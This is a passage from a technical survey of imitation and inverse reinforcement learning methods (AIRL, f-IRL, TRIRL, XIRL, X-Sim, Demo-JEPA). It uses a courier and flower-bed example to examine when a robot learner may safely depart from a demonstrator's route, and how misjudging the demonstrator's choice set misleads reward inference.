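Averaging explains part of the gain. If the pilot is typically 1 metre off at some moment, and the errors are independent, the average of 10 attempts is off by only about 0.3 metres. So the average can be a path the pilot was trying to fly but never flew. The method can also use advice about a manoeuvre, such as that the helicopter should not drift during an in-place flip.

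The improvement counts as intended because the pilot was attempting the same manoeuvre with the same helicopter each time, and the errors varied between attempts. The courier takes the same detour every time, so averaging any number of recordings still produces a path around the bed. The helicopter result supports removing a demonstrator's mistakes, but it is not evidence that a route the demonstrator never attempted would be welcome.

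### Maximum-entropy inference

Real demonstrators make mistakes, and a method that assumes perfect behaviour may find that no sensible reward fits. In 2008, Ziebart and colleagues proposed *maximum-entropy IRL*, which makes better behaviour more probable instead of certain. As Fu and colleagues write it, the probability of a run $\tau$ is

$$p_\theta(\tau) \;\propto\; p(s_0)\prod_t p(s_{t+1}\mid s_t,a_t)\; e^{\gamma^t r_\theta(s_t,a_t)}$$

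Here $r_\theta$ is a reward with adjustable parameters $\theta$, and the other factors represent the starting state and the dynamics. The method searches for the $\theta$ that makes the recorded runs most probable.

If the dynamics are deterministic, the demonstrator produces each possible run with probability proportional to the exponential of its return. A demonstrator who behaves this way is *Boltzmann-rational*. A more general version multiplies the return by a constant $\beta$, and a larger $\beta$ means fewer mistakes.

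Imagine a courier on foot, who could go around the bed or across it, and take $\beta = 1$. If A is true, the probability of going around is

$$\frac{e^{-10}}{e^{-10}+e^{-4}} \approx 0.0025$$

If B is true, the probability of the detour is over 0.999999, so one recording of it is very strong evidence for B. With $\beta = 0.1$, the probability is 0.80 under B and 0.35 under the other reward, so the same recording is only weak evidence for B. For the courier with the cart, who has only one possible route, the probability is 1 under both rewards, and the recording does not help distinguish them.

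To fit the reward, the method repeatedly moves $\theta$ in the direction

$$\mathbb{E}_{\text{demonstrator}}\Big[\sum_t \frac{\partial r_\theta}{\partial\theta}\Big] - \mathbb{E}_{p_\theta}\Big[\sum_t \frac{\partial r_\theta}{\partial\theta}\Big]$$

When the reward is a weighted sum of features, fitting adjusts the weights using the difference between the demonstrator's feature totals and those the current reward would produce, and stops when the two agree. Diwan, Tateo and colleagues (2026), in *Trust Region Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, describe the causal version of the method in similar terms. It selects the policy with the highest entropy, meaning the most random, among all those with the demonstrator's occupancy.

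Maximum-entropy inference and occupancy matching lead to much the same behaviour when the learner has the demonstrator's body, but they differ when the body changes. State matching compares the learner's states with the demonstrator's again in the new body, whereas reward inference keeps the inferred reward and finds a new policy for it.

### How AIRL separates reward from dynamics

Classical maximum-entropy IRL has to solve a whole reinforcement learning problem after every change to $\theta$, which is too slow for a simulated ant. AIRL trains a classifier, the *discriminator*, to separate the demonstrator's steps from the learner's. Its simplest form is

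$$D(s,a) = \frac{e^{f(s,a)}}{e^{f(s,a)}+\pi(a\mid s)}$$

where $\pi(a \mid s)$ is the probability that the learner takes action $a$ in state $s$, and $f$ is a function that the method learns. $D$ is close to 1 for steps that look like the demonstrator's. The learner's reward is $\log D - \log(1-D)$, which simplifies to $f(s,a) - \log \pi(a \mid s)$. Discriminator and policy take turns to improve until the learner's steps are indistinguishable from the demonstrator's and $D$ is one half everywhere.

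At that point, $f$ equals the logarithm of the demonstrator's own action probabilities. Fu and colleagues show that this logarithm is the *advantage* of each action, which measures how good the action is compared with the others in that state. The advantage is a valid reward in the original environment, but it depends on the demonstrator's dynamics. In a maze where the only way past a wall is on the left, turning left has a high advantage. If someone then moves the wall, the learned reward is still higher for turning left.

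A 1999 result by Ng, Harada and Russell shows how to separate the two. *Reward shaping* adds $\gamma\Phi(s') - \Phi(s)$ to the reward for a step from $s$ to $s'$, where $\Phi$ can be any function of the state, and leaves the optimal policy unchanged. With no discounting, the added terms cancel along a route except for the values of $\Phi$ at its two ends, so their sum is the same for every route from the gate to the door.

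The terms cancel only if the reward uses the state that the agent actually reaches. A reward that depends only on the current state and action can encode the next state that the action led to under the original dynamics. Once the dynamics change, the action leads to a different state and the terms no longer cancel.

AIRL therefore splits the learned function in two:

$$f(s,s') = g(s) + \gamma h(s') - h(s)$$

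The term $g$ is meant to represent the reward, and $h$ the shaping. Because $g$ depends only on the state, it can't specify which action to take. Fu and colleagues prove that if the true reward also depends only on the state and the dynamics are deterministic, $g$ recovers the true reward and $h$ recovers the expected return from each state, each up to a constant.

Adding a constant to the reward for every step doesn't change which route is best if all runs have the same length, but it can if runs end at the door. Adding 2, for example, would turn A's penalty of 1 per step into a reward of 1, and the 10-step route would then score higher than the 4-step one.

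The proof also assumes that the demonstrator's dynamics link all the states. Two states are linked if the agent could reach either of them in one step from some third state, or if a chain of such links connects them. The cart cannot enter the flower bed, so the squares in the bed are not linked to the rest. The proof therefore gives no assurance about the reward in the bed, where the legged robot needs it to be correct.

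### AIRL in a changed maze and a changed body

Fu and colleagues learned rewards in the original maze and the original ant, then trained new policies on them in the maze with the moved wall and the ant with two disabled legs. The scores are averages over five runs:

| What the learner used | Maze with moved wall | Ant with two disabled legs |
|---|---|---|
| True reward | −8.45 | 315.5 |
| AIRL reward from states only | −8.82 | 130.3 |
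| AIRL reward from states and actions | −31.2 | −41.4 |
| Policy learned by GAIL | −29.9 | −58.8 |

The state-only reward did almost as well as the true one in the maze, while the reward that included actions sent the learner towards the old path, which was now blocked. With the state-only reward, the damaged ant scored only 41% of what it did with the true reward, but it learned to move in a way that the demonstrator never had. The original ant ran sideways, while the damaged one turned to face forward and crawled on its two hind legs.

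Leaving out actions can make imitation worse even when the learner has the same body as the demonstrator. On a simulated cheetah, adversarial inverse reinforcement learning (AIRL) scored 1,840 with actions and 892 without them, compared with 1,811 for the demonstrator.

Other groups have had trouble getting AIRL to work, as the SAIL comparison showed. Ni, Sikchi and colleagues (2020), in *f-IRL*, rebuilt AIRL with a different reinforcement learning algorithm and tuned it extensively, but it still earned at most 1% of the demonstrator's return on three of four simulated bodies and 19% on the fourth.

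### Why an imitation score is not yet a reward

GAIL also produces a score for each step, but Fu and colleagues explain why that score can't be reused in a new body. When training succeeds, GAIL's discriminator outputs 0.5 for everything, so a new learner would get no guidance from it. Diwan and colleagues describe such scores as local corrections that depend on what the current policy is doing.

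The garden shows how misleading a score can be before it goes flat. If the discriminator compares only states, its ideal output is

$$D(s) = \frac{\mu_D(s)}{\mu_D(s)+\mu^\pi(s)}$$

and the score $\log D - \log(1-D)$ is the logarithm of the demonstrator's share of time in a state divided by the learner's. Take a robot that is currently walking straight across the flowers. The courier never enters the bed, so its squares score minus infinity, whether or not the courier cares about flowers. The front door has a share of 0.1 on the courier's route and 0.25 on the robot's, so it scores $\log 0.4$, or about −0.9. The place where the parcel has to go gets a penalty because the robot spends too large a share of a shorter trip there.

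These scores push the robot back towards the courier's route, as intended. Once it is there, every square on the route scores zero, including the door, so the final scores give the robot no reason to deliver the parcel. The ratio for the flower bed is zero divided by zero, so the scores contain no information about it.

One way to test whether a method has learned a reward is to freeze the result and train a new policy on it from scratch, with the body and surroundings unchanged. Diwan and colleagues did this with AIRL, which is designed to learn a reusable reward. On a scale where expert performance is about 1, AIRL's original policy for the ant scored 0.59, while a new policy trained on its final reward scored only 0.10. On a one-legged hopper, the score fell from 0.68 to 0.12. In these runs, most of the performance depended on the discriminator changing along with the policy.

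### Matching states to obtain a fixed reward

Ni and colleagues' method, f-IRL, starts from state matching and ends with a reward. It looks for a reward on states such that a learner trained on it to completion has the demonstrator's state occupancy. In the version that uses the forward Kullback–Leibler divergence, a common measure of the difference between two distributions, each update moves the reward's parameters in the direction

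$$\operatorname{cov}_{\tau}\Big(\sum_t \frac{\mu_D(s_t)}{\mu_\theta(s_t)},\; \sum_t \nabla_\theta r_\theta(s_t)\Big)$$

where $\mu_\theta$ is the occupancy that the current reward produces, and the covariance is over the learner's runs. A run through states that the demonstrator visits more than the learner does has a large first sum, so the update raises the reward of such runs. The method then trains the policy on the new reward and repeats. At the end, the reward stays fixed.

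The fixed reward that f-IRL learned worked for training new policies. Ni and colleagues gave f-IRL a single demonstration, and policies trained on the resulting reward earned 93% of the demonstrator's return on the hopper, 88% on a two-legged walker, 102% on the cheetah and 82% on the ant. On the ant with two disabled legs, training on f-IRL's reward gave a score of 141.1, compared with 145.5 for their implementation of maximum-entropy IRL, so matching states and maximising likelihood did about equally well. Both scores were slightly above AIRL's published 130.3 but less than half of the 315.5 from the true reward.

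These results make it hard to treat state matching and reward inference as rival families of algorithms. Whether the learned reward permits a shortcut depends on the body used to fit it. If an engineer runs f-IRL with a simulated cart, neither the cart nor the courier ever enters the flowers, so the network can only extrapolate the reward there from other squares. If the engineer runs the same algorithm with the legged robot, early versions of the robot do enter the flowers, and the method lowers the reward there until the robot's occupancy matches the courier's. This second reward rules out the shortcut as firmly as SAIL does, again without any evidence that the courier objects to it.

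### Transfer tests in 2026

The newest methods transfer much better than AIRL. Diwan and colleagues' method, TRIRL, avoids solving a full reinforcement learning problem after each change to the reward. It lets the policy move only a short way from the previous one, then shrinks the change in reward by just enough to make the new policy optimal for it. The reward therefore never depends on a policy that is only half trained. The table gives normalised scores for new policies trained on each method's final reward:

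| Test | TRIRL | AIRL |
|---|---|---|
| Maze, unchanged | 0.98 | 0.35 |
| Maze, changed | 0.96 | 0.06 |
| Ant, unchanged | 0.63 | 0.10 |
| Ant, disabled legs | 0.89 | 0.42 |
| Cheetah, unchanged | 0.70 | 0.08 |
| Cheetah, in wind | 0.63 | 0.16 |
| Cheetah, Mars gravity | 0.30 | −0.10 |

Diwan and colleagues report that the damaged ant again learned to turn and move in a new way. But the cheetah scored low under Mars gravity, so a reward can work well after one change of dynamics and poorly after another.

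ConTraIRL learns separate representations of the dynamics and the goal, so it can combine a body from one set of demonstrations with a goal from another. When only the dynamics changed, it earned 97% of the expert's return on all four simulated bodies. TraIRL, an earlier reward-transfer method, earned 96% to 98%.

New combinations of dynamics and goal were harder. ConTraIRL earned 93 to 97% there, but only when given a fifth of the states from an expert's run in the new setting. On the cheetah, its score fell from 95% to 53% when Gui and colleagues halved these states, and to 4% when they removed them. Someone with the learner's abilities therefore had to have done the task already. Given the same states, a method that matches the expert's states directly, without learning a reward, earned 88 to 90%, far more than TraIRL's 50 to 57%.

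A reward inferred in one environment can do worse than copying the demonstrator's actions. In *Inferring Transferable Rewards via Active Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Villin, Freihaut and colleagues, 2026), learners saw 100 demonstrations in random environments with 20 states and 5 actions, then were tested on 1,000 new sets of dynamics. The measure was the largest shortfall from optimal return, multiplied by 100. When the available training environments varied widely, reward inference from a single environment had a shortfall of 24.4, against 20.0 for behaviour cloning. Demonstrations from several well-chosen environments reduced the shortfall for reward inference to 12.6. When the training environments all revealed the same information about the reward, the methods performed similarly on those environments.

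### From an estimated reward to a decision

Even when a reward suits the new environment, the estimate of it contains errors, which the learner optimises along with the reward. Hao, van der Laan and colleagues (2026) study how much damage this does in *Reward Transfer from Inverse Reinforcement Learning*. They have demonstrations from a source environment, and data without rewards or expert behaviour from a target environment with different dynamics.

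The obvious approach is modular. The learner first estimates the reward from the source, then treats the estimate as fixed while it solves the target problem. Each stage has an equation to satisfy, and with limited data the first stage leaves some error, $b_1$, which passes straight into the target reward. Hao and colleagues propose solving both stages together. Near the solution, this is equivalent to replacing the target equation's error $b_2$ with

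$$\tilde b_2 = b_2 + M\,b_1$$

where $M$ converts an error in the source equation into the correction that the target reward needs. To a first approximation, the leftover error from fitting the source then cancels. Errors in the estimated dynamics do not cancel.

They tested both approaches in a simulator of sepsis treatment with 128 patient states and 8 combinations of treatments. The source data had 2,500 episodes and the target data had 25,000. In the setting where the target policy was least random, solving both stages together cut the average squared error in estimated state values from 83.4 to 6.7. But regret, the loss from following the learned policy instead of the best one, only fell from 0.171 to 0.168. In two settings where the target policy was more random, regret fell by about 4% and 1%.

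Estimated values improved twelvefold, but decisions barely changed because the modular approach was already choosing nearly the same treatments. A third variant's reward error was more than three times the modular method's, 18.6 against 5.6, and it still had a regret of 0.168. A good decision therefore does not always require an accurate reward, at least when the new environment resembles the old one. This also means that a good decision in the target environment is weak evidence that the learner has found what the demonstrator cares about.

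An assumption about rewards limits what these results imply for shortcuts. Different rewards can produce the same behaviour in the source, so Hao and colleagues choose between them by fixing the average reward of a reference policy in every state. In the sepsis test, the reference policy was to give no treatment. They say that this choice is an assumption and that they do not aim to resolve the ambiguity. If giving no treatment is worse for some patients than they assume, the learner can reproduce the doctor's choices in the source and still choose badly in the target.

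The error bounds also require coverage, meaning that the source data must include every state and action that the best target policy uses. The bounds weaken as the target policy relies on states that are rarer in the source. If the legged robot crosses the flower bed, it spends a quarter of its time on each of three squares where the courier spent none. The ratio in the bound is then 0.25 divided by zero, so the bound no longer guarantees anything. This problem did not arise in the simulator, because changing how probable each transition was did not make new ones possible, so the learner never had a route that the demonstrator lacked.

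## The case for matching outcomes and leaving the route open

Many roboticists take a position between matching every state and inferring a whole reward. The learner reproduces the outcome the demonstrator achieved, such as a parcel at a door, but finds its own way to do so. It doesn't have to put its body where the demonstrator's was, and nobody has to estimate how much the courier cares about the flowers.

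Matching outcomes suits cases where the demonstrator and the learner have different bodies and so do the same job differently. Zakka and colleagues give the example of putting five pens into a cup. A person is likely to scoop up all five at once, while a gripper with two fingers may have to move them one at a time. The hand and the gripper pass through few of the same states, but both end with the pens in the cup.

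### Choosing what to match

State matching already involves some choice of features, as when Liu and colleagues compared an ant with a moving point by location alone. Outcome matching goes further in the same direction. Let $\tau$ be a run, $\tau_D$ the demonstrated run, and $\psi(\tau)$ the part of a run that the learner has to reproduce. The learner may then do anything in the set

$$P_\psi = \{\tau : \psi(\tau) = \psi(\tau_D)\}$$

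At one extreme, $\psi$ contains the full pose of the body at every moment, but it could instead contain the path of the hand, the motion of the objects, a few waypoints in order, or only the final state. If a coarser summary $\psi'$ can be calculated from $\psi$, as the final position can be from the whole path, then every run that matches the demonstration on $\psi$ also matches it on $\psi'$, so $P_\psi \subseteq P_{\psi'}$. Dropping a feature therefore keeps every permitted run and may add shortcuts.

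Leaving the route open requires a stronger assumption, that the demonstrator's return depends only on the summary $\psi(\tau)$. If it does, every permitted run is worth as much to them as the original. The coarser the summary, the fewer rewards meet that condition. The learner also needs a criterion for choosing among the permitted runs, usually speed or effort.

Suppose the robot in the garden takes the fastest route that matches whatever the engineer told it to match. The bed is again three squares by three against a wall, and the courier's path turns at two corners.

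| What the robot must match | Fastest permitted route | Return if A is true | Return if B is true |
|---|---|---|---|
| Position at every moment | Courier's path, 10 steps | −10 | −10 |
| The two corners and the door, in order | Courier's path, 10 steps | −10 | −10 |
| The same, but within one square of each corner | Through the outer row of flowers, 8 steps | −8 | −28 |
| The door only | Straight across, 4 steps | −4 | −24 |

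Matching the corners exactly stops the robot from crossing the bed, which matching only the final position allows. But waypoints are a weaker safeguard when they are matched loosely or spaced far apart. A tolerance of one square is enough to send the robot through the outer row of flowers. If the engineer keeps only the door and the halfway point of the courier's path, 99 of the 100 routes of 10 steps go through flowers.

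It also matters what the robot has to match. If it must reproduce the parcel's path, it still has to carry the parcel around the bed, though a robot with a long enough arm could hold the parcel over the path while walking in the flowers. If it must reproduce the final state of the whole garden, crossing the bed fails, because the flowers are still flattened when the robot reaches the door. But matching the final state doesn't rule out harm that leaves no trace, such as cutting through a neighbour's garden on a gravel path.

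### Progress towards a final picture

XIRL, a method from Zakka and colleagues, is an early attempt to learn what counts as progress from videos of demonstrators with different bodies. It trains an encoder $\phi$ that turns each video frame into a list of numbers, without needing labels for which frames correspond across videos. For a frame at time $t$ in one video, it computes the closest match in a second video as a weighted average of that video's encoded frames, then finds the frame in the first video closest to that match. If the encoder captures how far the task has progressed, this frame should also be at time $t$, so training penalises the squared gap between the two times.

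The reward is then the negative squared distance to the goal:

$$r(s) = -\frac{1}{\kappa}\,\lVert \phi(s) - g \rVert^2$$

Here $\phi(s)$ is the encoding of the current image, $g$ is the average encoding of the final frames of all the demonstration videos, and $\kappa$ is a scale factor. The formula contains no reference path. A learner gets more reward the sooner the scene resembles a finished task.

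In the debris-sweeping task, Zakka and colleagues held out each of the four bodies in turn and trained it on XIRL's reward, which was learned from videos of the other three. The held-out bodies needed less practice with this reward than with other learned rewards. Zakka and Zeng (2022), in *Robot See, Robot Do*, put the advantage at roughly 2 to 4 times. XIRL's reward was also at least as efficient as the true reward, because it gives credit for partial progress.

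Neither account reports a learner that found its own strategy. The best candidate is the held-out long stick, which learned from slower bodies. It had only 50 steps to finish, fewer than any of those bodies averaged in their demonstrations, so when it succeeded it probably pushed several pieces of debris at once. But Zakka and colleagues plot its success rate without describing its route, and the medium stick may sometimes have done the same in its own videos.

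For a second set of videos, Zakka and colleagues filmed nine kinds of "hand", including tweezers, ski gloves and kitchen tongs, moving five pens into one cup and then from there into another. A bare hand took 10.8 seconds on average and a pair of clamps 38.1. Under the learned reward, a run that left the pens in the first cup scored about half as much as a complete one. The researchers did not train a robot on this task. A robot could have reached the final picture sooner by putting the pens straight into the second cup. That shortcut would have failed the task, which was to fill both cups in turn, but a reward based on the last frame does not rule it out.

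### Following the object instead of the hand

In *X-Sim*, Dan, Kedia and colleagues (2025) train a robot to move objects along the route a person demonstrated, but let it choose how to move its arm. They film the person with a depth camera, scan each object with a phone app, and track the object's position and rotation through the video. They then rebuild the scene in a simulator, where a robot arm practises moving the objects through the same poses. They train a camera-based policy on 500 simulated runs per task and use it to control a real arm.

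The reward in the simulator comes from a series of object poses sampled from the video, which serve as targets. Apart from a few smaller terms, it is

$$r = \big(1-\tanh(\alpha_d\, d_{\text{pos}})\big) + \big(1-\tanh(\alpha_\theta\, d_{\text{rot}})\big) + 2i$$

where $d_{\text{pos}}$ and $d_{\text{rot}}$ measure how far the object is from the current target in position and rotation, $\alpha_d$ and $\alpha_\theta$ set how quickly the credit falls with distance, and $i$ is the number of the current target. Another term rewards the robot for bringing its gripper near the object. The next target becomes active only when the object is within a set tolerance of the current one. The first two terms add up to at most 2, so the extra 2 for each new target ensures that the robot never loses by moving on. A robot that took the object straight to its final place would be stuck on an early target and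 miss the later bonuses.

Dan and colleagues tested X-Sim on five real tasks, such as putting a shoe on a rack and hanging a mug by its handle, with ten trials each. One comparison method, which repeats the path of the person's hand relative to the object, did well on the kitchen tasks, where the arm could move much as the person had. It failed on the tabletop tasks, where the person's movements were impossible for the arm or had different effects. X-Sim's average progress through the tasks was about 30% higher than that of the hand-tracking methods. In a harder version of a mustard bottle task, X-Sim succeeded 90% of the time after one minute of human video, while behaviour cloning succeeded 70% of the time after ten minutes of robot demonstrations.

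These results support letting the learner use different hand motions when its body cannot copy the demonstrator's. They also show the benefit of still following the object's demonstrated path. For example, if a person carries a full mug upright, the tracked rotation requires the robot to hold it upright too, at least at the sampled poses. Video2Policy, another method that Dan and colleagues discuss, takes only the first and last object states from a video, which would permit tipping the mug on the way.

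The protection covers only objects that someone chose to scan. X-Sim also works only with rigid objects, so it could not track the flowers as they bent, even if an engineer thought to include them.

### Demo-JEPA and predicted subgoals

*Demo-JEPA* (He, Li and colleagues, 2026) treats a demonstration as a description of future states. The robot watches one video of another arm, predicts what its own camera should show next, and plans its own actions to reach that state.

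The method builds on a joint-embedding predictive architecture (JEPA), a network that learns to predict an encoding of future video frames instead of their pixels, so it can leave out details such as background texture. He et al. train an existing JEPA, V-JEPA 2.1, on the learner's own experience. This produces the learner's dynamics model, which takes the current encoding, the arm's position and a sequence of actions and predicts the encoding that will follow.

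A separate network, the Dreamer Predictor, turns the demonstration into subgoals. Its inputs are the encodings of the learner's current image, $z^{L}_k$, and of two frames from the demonstration, $z^{D}_k$ and $z^{D}_{k+n}$, which are $n$ frames apart. Its output is a prediction $\hat z$ of what the learner should see $n$ frames later. He and colleagues train it on paired videos of the two arms doing the same task, minimising

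$$\left\lVert \hat z\big(z^{L}_k,\, z^{D}_k,\, z^{D}_{k+n}\big) - z^{L}_{k+n} \right\rVert^2$$

To choose an action, the robot samples many action sequences and uses its dynamics model to predict where each one leads. It keeps the sequences that end closest to the subgoal, samples new ones around them, and repeats. Then it takes the first action of the resulting plan and looks again. It moves on to the next part of the demonstration only once it is within a threshold distance of the current subgoal.

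The learner was a Franka arm. The demonstrator was a Sawyer arm in simulation and a UR5e arm in the real world. He and colleagues compared Demo-JEPA with VPP, which bases its actions on features from a video prediction model, and XSkill, which matches videos to a shared library of skills. The table gives average success rates, with 30 trials per task in simulation and 20 on the real robot:

| Test | Demo-JEPA | VPP | XSkill |
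|---|---|---|---|
| Simulation, familiar tasks | 0.31 | 0.47 | 0.39 |
| Simulation, tasks known only from video | 0.45 | 0.28 | 0.17 |
| Simulation, new tasks | 0.36 | 0.04 | 0.03 |
| Real robot, familiar tasks | 0.43 | 0.65 | 0.45 |
| Real robot, tasks known only from video | 0.55 | 0.53 | 0.40 |
| Real robot, new tasks | 0.25 | 0.00 | 0.05 |

Demo-JEPA did worst on familiar tasks and much better than the others on new ones. On the real robot, it led by one success in 40 trials on tasks known only from video, so its real-robot advantage is clear only on new tasks.

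Translating the subgoals into the learner's own view was essential. When He and colleagues used the demonstrator's future frames directly as goals, the robot failed every task. With ideal goals taken from recordings of the Franka arm itself, which would not be available in normal use, success on new tasks rose only to 0.42 in simulation and 0.28 on the real robot. Most of the remaining failures therefore come from the dynamics model and the planning, not from misreading the demonstration.

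He and colleagues present this as separating a demonstration's intent from its execution, but the robot still follows the route closely because it has to reach every subgoal in the order shown. The camera image normally includes the arm, so a subgoal covers the arm's position as well as the object's. In simulation, the training pairs came from making both arms move their grippers through the same poses, which teaches the predictor where the Franka arm would be at the same point in the movement. A robot trained this way in the garden would set its next subgoal a little further along the courier's path. The method usefully lets a learner find its own actions between closely spaced waypoints, but it doesn't let the learner take a shortcut that skips them.

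### The Imitator Game

*The Imitator Game* (Zhou, Cai and colleagues, 2026) tests how well robots cope as less of a demonstration can be copied. Its dataset has more than 20,000 pairs of human and robot recordings, about half of them with a simulated robot, covering over 50 tasks in settings such as kitchens, shops and laboratories. A robot watches a person do a task, then must do it in its own scene, which differs from the person's to one of four degrees.

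One example is a person making tea with a tea bag. At level L0, the robot has the same objects in the same places and can repeat the motion. At L1, the tea bag has moved, so the robot needs a different motion to reach the same final state. At L2, it has loose tea leaves, so it can still make tea but cannot reproduce the exact final state. At L3, it has only matcha powder, which it has to mix instead of steep. The robot is not told which level it faces. The levels resemble increasingly coarse features, from the motion to the purpose.

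Zhou and colleagues trained nine models, in 15 variants, and tested four on real robots. The table shows how often people judged the robots successful on five new tasks, after fine-tuning on 10 demonstrations per task. Each average covers about 300 trials. XSkill was the best of the four overall.

| Level | Robot's scene | What it can still reproduce | Average of four models | XSkill |
|---|---|---|---|---|
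| L0 | Same objects, same places | The motion | 0.42 | 0.53 |
| L1 | Same objects, moved | The objects' final state | 0.42 | 0.57 |
| L2 | Different object of the same kind | The task | 0.39 | 0.56 |
| L3 | Object of a different kind | The purpose | 0.29 | 0.29 |

Without fine-tuning, the robots did much worse on new tasks. The best success rate in simulation was 0.13, and the best on a real robot, again XSkill's, was 0.29.

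The real robots coped with moved objects and similar substitutes but had more trouble when an object needed different handling (L3). XSkill accounts for most of the drop at L3, while one of the other models scored 0.33 at both L2 and L3. A low score at L3 doesn't always mean that the robot misunderstood the purpose, because some failures were physical. When the task was to put a remote control in a box, the robot often grasped the remote but then failed to lift it high enough for the substitute container or let go too early.

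In simulation, by contrast, average success on the training tasks was 0.62, 0.57, 0.48 and 0.63 from L0 to L3, so L3 was no harder than L0. Zhou and colleagues explain that simulated substitutes could often be handled much like the originals, and that their simulated L2 also switched which arm performed the task.

They also checked whether the robots used the video at all, by replacing it with a video of an unrelated task. One model's success on familiar tasks fell from 0.67 to zero, but another's fell only from 0.81 to 0.30. The second model could sometimes infer the task from the objects in front of it.

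The Imitator Game cannot show whether a robot should take a shortcut, because the scene forced every substitution. The robot with matcha powder, for example, had no tea bag. No robot had to choose between the route it had seen and a better one. The difference between the demonstrator's body and the robot's also stayed roughly the same throughout. The training data covered L3 as fully as the other levels, so a robot could succeed there without inventing the substitution.

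At L0, Zhou and colleagues expect the robot to preserve the demonstrated motion as closely as the scene permits. A robot that found a quicker way to make the tea would therefore have been graded as imitating less well, even if the person preferred the quicker way.

### Who chooses the features

The main objection to outcome matching is that someone has to decide which features matter, and this decision determines whether a shortcut is allowed. In The Imitator Game's simulated kettle task, for example, success means that at least 20 units of liquid end up in the cup and no more than 20 are spilled. Without the second condition, a robot could pass by filling the cup while spilling any amount. Zhou and colleagues knew to add it because everyone knows that spilling is bad. They also left out L3 for some tasks, including pouring a chemical reagent, because substituting equipment there could be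 dangerous. Both decisions came from the researchers' own knowledge, not from the demonstrations.

Defenders can reply that every approach involves such a choice. Full state matching needs a distance between states, and apprenticeship learning needs a list of features that the reward might depend on. This is true, but the effect of a mistake depends on the approach. If the engineer forgets about the flowers, a robot that matches the whole path still avoids them, while one that matches only the final position walks through them.

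Another reply is to learn the features from varied demonstrators, as XIRL does. If a stick and a gripper move in different ways but leave the debris in the same place, the movement is probably incidental. This works for features that vary between demonstrations, but not for a feature that stays the same because no demonstrator could change it. In a thousand videos of carts, the flowers look the same from start to finish, so representing them would not help XIRL's encoder measure progress, which is what it is trained to do. A robot that flattened the flowers might still match the final picture.

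People could also tell the learner what matters. *Representation Alignment from Human Feedback for Cross-Embodiment Reward Learning from Mixed-Quality Demonstrations* (2024) uses human feedback when some demonstrations fail, a setting XIRL does not cover. The Imitator Game instead gave its language-instructed models a detailed caption of the video, including the task's purpose, and human annotators checked every caption. The only such model tested on real robots, π0.5, still fell from 0.44 at L0 to 0.28 at L3. On new tasks without fine-tuning, it succeeded about 4% of the time, while the three models that watched the video averaged between about 20% and 30%. A caption stating the purpose was not enough for this model, though physical clumsiness explains many of its failures. A caption would also have to mention the flowers, and someone who has always pushed a cart around them may not think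 to include them.

A more cautious option is to match coarser features only when the learner can't match the finer ones. Zhou and colleagues set this standard for their robots. It handles the missing tea bag well, since the robot gives up the exact motion only when it has to. But the legged robot in the garden can always follow the courier's path, so under this rule it would never take a shortcut, even a welcome one.

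## Whether the demonstrator could have taken the shortcut

The fact that a demonstrator did not take a route is evidence against that route only if the demonstrator could have taken it. So a learner needs to know, or assume, what else the courier could have done before drawing any conclusion from the courier's detour.

Let $C$ be the choice set, the behaviours that the demonstrator could actually have shown. For a Boltzmann-rational demonstrator, Freedman and colleagues calculate how strongly a learner should believe in a reward $r_\theta$ after seeing demonstration $c$. With a known outcome for each option, their formula is

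$$P(\theta \mid c, C) \;\propto\; \frac{e^{\beta r_\theta(c)}}{\sum_{c' \in C} e^{\beta r_\theta(c')}}\; P(\theta)$$

where $r_\theta(c)$ is the return of $c$ under that reward and $P(\theta)$ is the belief before the demonstration. The fraction is the likelihood, the probability that someone with reward $r_\theta$ would choose $c$. The choice set affects only the sum in the denominator. Each option that the learner adds to $C$ makes the demonstrated behaviour less probable, most of all under rewards that favour the new option.

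Economists arrived at the same choice formula independently. *Dynamic Discrete Choice and Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Rawat and Rust, 2026) surveys both fields and describes a decision maker who chooses among feasible actions, given beliefs about what each action will do. A machine watching a person can misjudge both which actions are feasible for that person and what the person believes they will do.

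### The courier's detour under different assumptions

Suppose the learner starts with equal belief in reward A, which charges only for steps, and reward B, which also charges 20 for crossing the flowers. With $\beta = 1$, the detour leads to these beliefs:

| Courier | Learner's assumption | Likelihood if A is true | Likelihood if B is true | Belief in B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| With a cart | Could not cross | 1 | 1 | 0.5 |
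| With a cart | Could cross | 0.0025 | almost 1 | 0.9975 |
| On foot | Could cross | 0.0025 | almost 1 | 0.9975 |
| On foot | Could not cross | 1 | 1 | 0.5 |

In the second row, the learner is almost certain that the courier cares about the flowers, even though the recording contains no information about them. More data makes this worse, and a second recording of the same cart would raise the belief to 0.99999.

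In the fourth row, the engineer makes the opposite error and assumes that the courier couldn't cross, perhaps because most couriers use carts and can't. The courier actually took the longer route to spare the flowers, and the learner ignored that choice.

With the right choice set, the learner's belief about the cart courier stays at 0.5, which at least accurately reflects what the recording shows. The belief won't change until the learner sees something else, such as the same courier working under different dynamics. Villin and colleagues let the learner request such demonstrations.

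Overestimating the cart courier's options makes the robot too careful, but the same kind of error can also make a robot reckless. Suppose a courier on foot has reward B, but a parked van blocks the path, so the only way to the door is through the flowers. If the learner doesn't know about the van, it compares the crossing with a detour that was not available. The likelihood of crossing is then 0.9975 under A and about 0.0000008 under B, so its belief in B falls below one in a million. The robot will then walk through flower beds whenever that saves a step, even though the courier hated doing so.

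Rawat and Rust explain that when people's choices look random, economists often assume that the person is choosing sensibly but the observer sees only some of what the person sees. Treating the unseen part as random noise would not be enough in the case of the van, because the van removed an option altogether.

### Five ways to get the choice set wrong

Freedman and colleagues classify these errors by how the robot's assumed set of options compares with the person's real one, and by whether the person could actually choose the best option across both sets, judged by the person's true reward. They leave out cases where the person does something the robot assumed was impossible, because the robot can then detect that its assumption is wrong and fall back on some safe behaviour.

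If the learner wrongly thinks the courier's cart can cross, the learner's set is too large. This is a class A2 error if B is true, because the best option is the detour the courier took. It is a class B2 error if A is true, because the best option is then a crossing that only the learner thinks is possible. If the learner fails to recognize that a walking courier can cross, that is a class A1 error if B is true.

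To measure the damage from each class of error, Freedman and colleagues simulated people and robots in four grids of 20 by 20 squares. Some squares contained lava, and the goal was in the corner opposite the start. The reward had a weight for lava, a weight for each moment and a fixed bonus of 2 for the goal. In each grid, they drew six pairs of choice sets per class of error, giving 24 cases per class. The simulated person picked the best route in their own set, and the robot updated its belief using the wrong set. *Regret* is how much less return the robot gets than one that updated on the right set. A negative value means the error helped.

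| Class | Robot's assumed set | Who has the best option | Mean regret |
|---|---|---|---|
| A1 | Only part of the person's set | Both | 0.04 |
| A2 | The person's set and more | Both | −0.04 |
| A3 | Overlaps with the person's set | Both | −0.001 |
| B2 | The person's set and more | Robot's set only | 0.228 |
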